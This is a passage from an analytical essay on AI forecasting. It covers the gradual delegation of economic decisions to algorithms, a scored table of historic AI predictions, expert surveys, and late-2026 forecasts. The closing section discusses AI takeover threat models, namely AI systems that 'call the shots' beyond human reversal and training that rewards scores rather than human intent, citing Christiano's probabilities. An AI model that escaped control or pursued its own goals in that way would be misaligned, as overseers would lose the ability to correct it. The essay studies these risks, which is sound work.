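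The example of the king supports their argument less than it seems to, because English kings lost power through open conflict. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and beheaded one king, and another fled the country. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar objection to the whole theory. In the accounts he examines, every feedback makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise and fight, possibly before the most powerful AI exists, because they react to what they think is coming.

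The example of Chile's lorry owners supports his point, since they nearly stopped a national economy. But they could do so because the lorries could not run without them. A strike by the former owners of self-driving lorries would achieve nothing. This kind of opposition works best early, while the economy still depends on people, which is also when the harm is hardest to see. As Davidson thinks, a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, but responding becomes harder the longer they wait.

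Davidson also asks why the few people who lead the most powerful countries and AI companies would let themselves lose power. With honest AI advisers, they would see the danger, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. He thinks they would fail to keep power only if the AI didn't do what its users wanted. This is a strong objection to the claim that *all* of humanity would lose control, but it is much less comforting for everyone else, who couldn't reverse anything whether or not the leaders kept power.

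Handing over decisions is not always bad. Davidson argues that refusing to let a wise and well-motivated AI make them could be a grave mistake. People already let surgeons and pilots make decisions for them, for good reasons. But they can switch to another surgeon, while a country that handed its whole economy to AI might not be able to take back control.

### How much AI directs in late 2026

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that people had so far delegated few economic choices to algorithms. Official statistics can't easily show how much this has changed, because they record who bought something but not whether a person or a program chose it. Evidence of a change therefore has to come from particular markets.

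Software has gone furthest in financial trading, where it places most orders on American stock exchanges. Most of this software does one narrow job and has nothing like general-purpose reasoning. On 6 May 2010, share prices that were already falling dropped by another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices the same day, and regulators later required automatic pauses when a price moves too fast.

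Programs set many prices besides air and taxi fares. The economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that had apparently started using pricing software. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only when all of them had adopted it. The programs may have learned not to undercut each other without being told to. A station owner can switch the software off but has little reason to while it raises profits, and the drivers who pay more can't switch it off.

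Advice can have a similar effect when nearly everyone takes it. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. ProPublica reported in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90 per cent of its suggestions, and in 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, accusing it of helping landlords avoid competing. Each landlord could have rejected the suggestions, but the software still had a lot of influence over what tenants paid.

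Walmart began using a chatbot in 2021 to negotiate with some of its smaller suppliers, and the chatbot reached agreements with about two thirds of them in the first trial. Walmart's buyers decided in advance what it could offer. Visa, Mastercard and Google built similar limits into the payment systems for AI agents that they announced in 2025. In Google's version, the customer signs a digital instruction that states what the agent may buy and under what conditions.

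Agents with more freedom still handle very little money. The 15 businesses in MMM-Bench took in only $826 in total, and Andon Labs could close Luna's shop at any time. The best-known case of an AI with wealth of its own is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became linked to a cryptocurrency in 2024 and received over a million dollars' worth of it. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the money.

Most AI in the economy of late 2026 therefore either advises people or acts within limits they set. Companies can test whether those limits still give people control. A supermarket chain could run its bread supply without AI for one week a year, much as banks practise switching to their backup systems. The extra cost of that week would show how expensive it was to take the decisions back. If the cost rose every year, or the chain no longer dared to run the test, its managers would know they were losing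 control well before anyone formally gave it up.

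## How dated forecasts have fared, and what forecasters say now

Most of the famous predictions have passed their deadlines, so we can judge how well they did. In this table, "met late" means the event happened after the forecaster's date, and "unmet" means the date has passed and the event still hasn't happened.

| Forecaster | Target | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | World chess champion | 1967 | Met late (1997) |
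| | Discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Met late (1996 or 2026) |
| | Music that critics respect | 1967 | Met late, with no agreed date |
| | Most psychological theories take the form of programs | 1967 | Unmet |
| Simon, 1960 | Any work a man can do | 1980 | Unmet |
| | Run a corporation | 1985 | Unmet |
| Good, 1962 | A machine that designs better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 | Unmet |
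| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Unmet |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Unmet |
| Shannon, 1984 | World chess champion | 2001 | Met on time (1997) |
| | Poem in the *New Yorker* | 2001 | Unmet (no known case) |
| | Prove the Riemann hypothesis | 2001 | Met late (2026, with a mathematician) |
| | Beat the prime rate by 50 per cent | 2001 | Arguably met on time |
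| Solomonoff, 1985 | Near-human problem solving in chosen fields | Mid-1990s to early 2020s | Unmet by then, partly met since in mathematics |
| | Many times the capacity of the computer science community | 2022–2076 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | World chess champion | About 1998 | Met on time (1997) |
| Moravec, 1998 | A brain's computing power for $1,000 | 2020s | Very nearly met by 2025 |
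| Moravec, 1990s | Robot with human intellectual abilities | 2040 | Not yet due |

A few entries are judgement calls. EQP's 1996 proof counts as the new theorem if a person may choose the question. Otherwise the best candidate is Claude's August 2026 result on the zeros of the zeta function. The computer-run Medallion fund returned well over 30 per cent a year in the 1990s, several times the prime rate, but people kept rewriting its programs and it traded much else besides shares.

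The forecasts that came true on time, or nearly, were about chess, investment returns and the price of computing, which people were already measuring. Kurzweil, for example, extrapolated from the steady rise in chess programs' ratings. No forecast of general ability came true on time.

Forecasters didn't always improve with experience. Good thought his machine was 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) reports that Moravec said in 2009 that a $1,000 computer matching the brain was still 20 to 30 years off. His earlier forecast of the 2020s now looks better than the revision.

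### Quotations to distrust

The table leaves out one of the most quoted early forecasts because Marvin Minsky, the founder of AI research at MIT to whom it was attributed, denied making it. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years.

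Muehlhauser lists several reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor, and gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

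Minsky may still have said something of the kind. He later recalled that in 1970 he had agreed with McCarthy's joke that AI would take between four and 400 years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it dates from 1981. Critics of early optimism don't need the *Life* quotation, because Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, that deadline passed in 1997.

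Some dates also change as people repeat them. The online *Timeline of AI timelines* dates Simon's "any work" line to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, which is another way to get 1985 as the deadline. It also gives 2010 as Moravec's 1988 forecast. In *Mind Children*, 2010 was when he expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's processing power, and he expected the software to take longer.

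### Is late the same as wrong?

A dated forecast claims both that something can happen and that it will happen by a certain time. Simon and Newell were right that a computer could become the best chess player, but it took 40 years instead of the ten they allowed. Shannon allowed 17 years for the Riemann hypothesis, and it took 42. Simon allowed 20 years for machines to do "any work", and 66 have passed.

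How much it matters that a forecast comes true late depends on what people would have done because of it. A young accountant who left the profession in 1960, expecting machines to take it over by 1980, would have given up a career for nothing. But a mathematician who decided in 1980 that no machine would ever settle a famous conjecture would have made a more important mistake, because it was about whether machines could do something rather than when.

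The same standard should apply to people who expect too little. Someone who said in 1957 that no computer would be chess champion before 2040 would have been wrong by 43 years, more than Simon and Newell were. But if a forecaster would count any eventual success as merely "late", the date adds nothing to the forecast.

### Always twenty years away

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used 257 predictions made from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave dates for the development of AI. Over a third of those 95 placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern as those not yet due. The predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years, even excluding those after 2100.

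Armstrong and his co-authors also found that experts' predicted dates were similar to those of non-experts. That finding calls for caution, because Muehlhauser's 2015 sources include a page from the research group AI Impacts about an error in the earlier paper on these data.

Muehlhauser suggests that the forecasts cluster because, when people have no idea how long something will take, ten years feels like the soonest they can reasonably say and more than 50 feels overconfident. He also noticed that the typical forecast had moved later by about a year for every year that passed.

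Much of this is probably guessing, but it can be reasonable to keep predicting that a breakthrough is the same number of years away. If the chance of a breakthrough were 3 per cent every year, the median wait would always be about 23 years, however long people had already waited. Confidence would still be unreasonable, because on the same assumption there is a one in seven chance of a breakthrough within five years and more than a one in five chance that it takes over 50.

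Experts judge best when they do similar tasks repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. People forecasting human-level AI have neither advantage. Armstrong and colleagues therefore trust explicit models more than expert judgement. They also distinguish progress that comes from steady hard work from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was solving the Riemann hypothesis, and they asked how anyone would predict when that would happen. The hypothesis was solved twelve years later.

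In the case studies by Armstrong and colleagues, credentials helped little. McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon were among those who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, and the group expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues think their forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available. Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI, but in 1965 he correctly predicted that the optimism would fade. Volunteers who checked Kurzweil's predictions from a 1999 book found them surprisingly good, but his own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

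### Who is in the sample

Muehlhauser's 2016 study looked at who makes these forecasts. Of 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI, five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. That is about 70 per cent of the total. (Muehlhauser also counts 29 "others", which would bring the total to 75 and the share down to 61 per cent.)

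Both studies rely on the same collection of forecasts, so they confirm each other less than two separate samples would. The collection was made for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky, one of those futurists, co-founded. It has only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 and leaves out Solomonoff's timetable, perhaps because he gave intervals instead of years.

A collection like this can show what people who publish forecasts tend to say. It can't show what the field as a whole believed, because researchers who expect nothing dramatic have little reason to write about it. A survey is better for that, and the earliest one Muehlhauser knows of dates from 1972. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when machines would reach adult human intelligence:

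| Answer | Share | Years this covers |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | Up to 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992–2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

The first group was wrong, but the third looks right, since the strongest case for human-level machines comes from systems released after 2022. So the most common answer in 1972 was also the most accurate, although the best-known forecasts of the period were far too optimistic. The survey didn't record how confident people were, so there is no way to tell careful estimates from guesses.

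### What surveys say now

Modern surveys ask for probabilities, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports AI researchers' median date for an even chance of human-level machines, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a similar one a year later. When the 2023 survey asked about every occupation instead, the median answer was 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how people responded to the wording.

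*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the newest large survey of experts, from April and May. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median year forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events.

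The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, leaving out the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't. On the same assumption, they gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, which puts an even chance in the late 2050s.

The survey is already dated. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The panel also answered before any of the famous mathematical results.

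### Recent forecasts have mostly been too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against about 18 months of AI progress and found that most were too low. Until recently, most people who studied AI forecasts had worried that they were too optimistic. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin.

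Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem such as one of the Clay Institute's seven. AI solved such a problem in 2026. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter said 81 per cent and the least optimistic quarter 30 per cent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

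Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the finding suits his views. But he also reports his own failed forecasts, including the 7 per cent chance he gave AI of solving one of the Clay problems by the end of 2027. He notes that most forecasters underestimated what AI could do but were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP by now.

Other checks are less one-sided. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on tests of ability and too low on revenue. Those forecasters expected human-level AI around 2030, much earlier than most researchers do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that, within the group, people who expected it by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's test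 scores and still disagree by decades about what high scores will lead to.

### The forecasts of late 2026

In November 2026 several well-known people gave new dates or probabilities. They were not all forecasting the same thing:

| Kind | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces a company's AI researchers | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
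| Ability | Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ability | Christiano | Superintelligence | About a third within a year, without a slowdown |
| Ability | Erdil | Research feedback makes AI far better than people | 10–20% within three years |
| Automation | Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Takeover | Christiano | AI that people can't stop | About 10% within a year |

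Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, mainly because of what it had done in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that AI was proving theorems without showing much ability to ask powerful questions. Patel replied that AI had solved a million-dollar problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company mostly wants a training method that works.

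The argument has a gap because Lean can check a proof with little computation, but finding out whether a training method works may take weeks and a great many processors. Small experiments need less computation, but their results don't always hold for large models. Patel also cites OpenAI's heaviest internal users of coding agents, whose spending rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day in one summer. That shows how much researchers value the agents, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

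In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still thinks it is naive to assume that a model like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because such a model lacks basic abilities to learn. His forecast depends on AI research being automated first and then removing that weakness.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Their test is whether a company would choose its automated researchers without any people over the world's best human researchers without AI. They moved their dates earlier, mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. From that estimate, they calculated that the real world was five months ahead of their scenario.

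Patel relies on the same METR finding, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped with Patel's essay. The agreement between the two forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, much like the agreement among the futurists in Muehlhauser's sample. If METR's estimate is too high, both forecasts lose one of their main supports.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, on Patel's podcast. They disagreed mostly about research feedback, in which a company's AI finds better ways to use its computers and data while the amount of both stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks this would more likely than not lead to AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that the gains would continue for many factors of ten. His median date for full automation is 2040, which makes him the cautious one in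 this group. That is still earlier than the expert panel's date for AGI, even though the panel's AGI doesn't include physical work.

### Takeover is a separate forecast

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This corresponds to the last row of the table of degrees of control, in which nobody can reverse the machines' decisions. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip".

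A week later, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, or "significantly more" if developers don't slow down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Without a slowdown, he also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence in that time. If a takeover within a year would require superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence would lead to a takeover more than 30 per cent of the time. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

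Someone could accept Christiano's forecast of AI's abilities and reject his forecast of a takeover, or the reverse. He bases the forecast of abilities on recent developments, including the hundreds of mathematical results and METR's finding. His reasons for expecting a takeover are older: training rewards a system for scoring well, which isn't the same as wanting what people want, and companies might not be able to stop in time or keep their models from being stolen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. If Christiano is right about the danger, better mathematics brings it nearer, but it isn't evidence that a capable system would try to take over.

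Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, spoke before Christiano. In Field's report, *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Hinton says superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compares the problem to a five-year-old supervising an adult. He gives no date there, so his remarks can't be scored as a forecast.

People find it hard to put numbers on risks like these. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered with a percentage, but roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X". Christiano has thought about the subject far longer than most survey respondents, but he also gave his figure loosely, as "more like a 10% risk than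 a 1% risk".

A year without a takeover would hardly test that figure, because someone undecided between 10 per cent and 1 per cent would move only from even odds to about 52 to 48 in favour of the lower number. The forecasts of ability are easier to test. Lifland and colleagues will have been too early if AI companies don't slow down and still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, and Patel will have been too early if AI doesn't match the best experts in every field by 2030.
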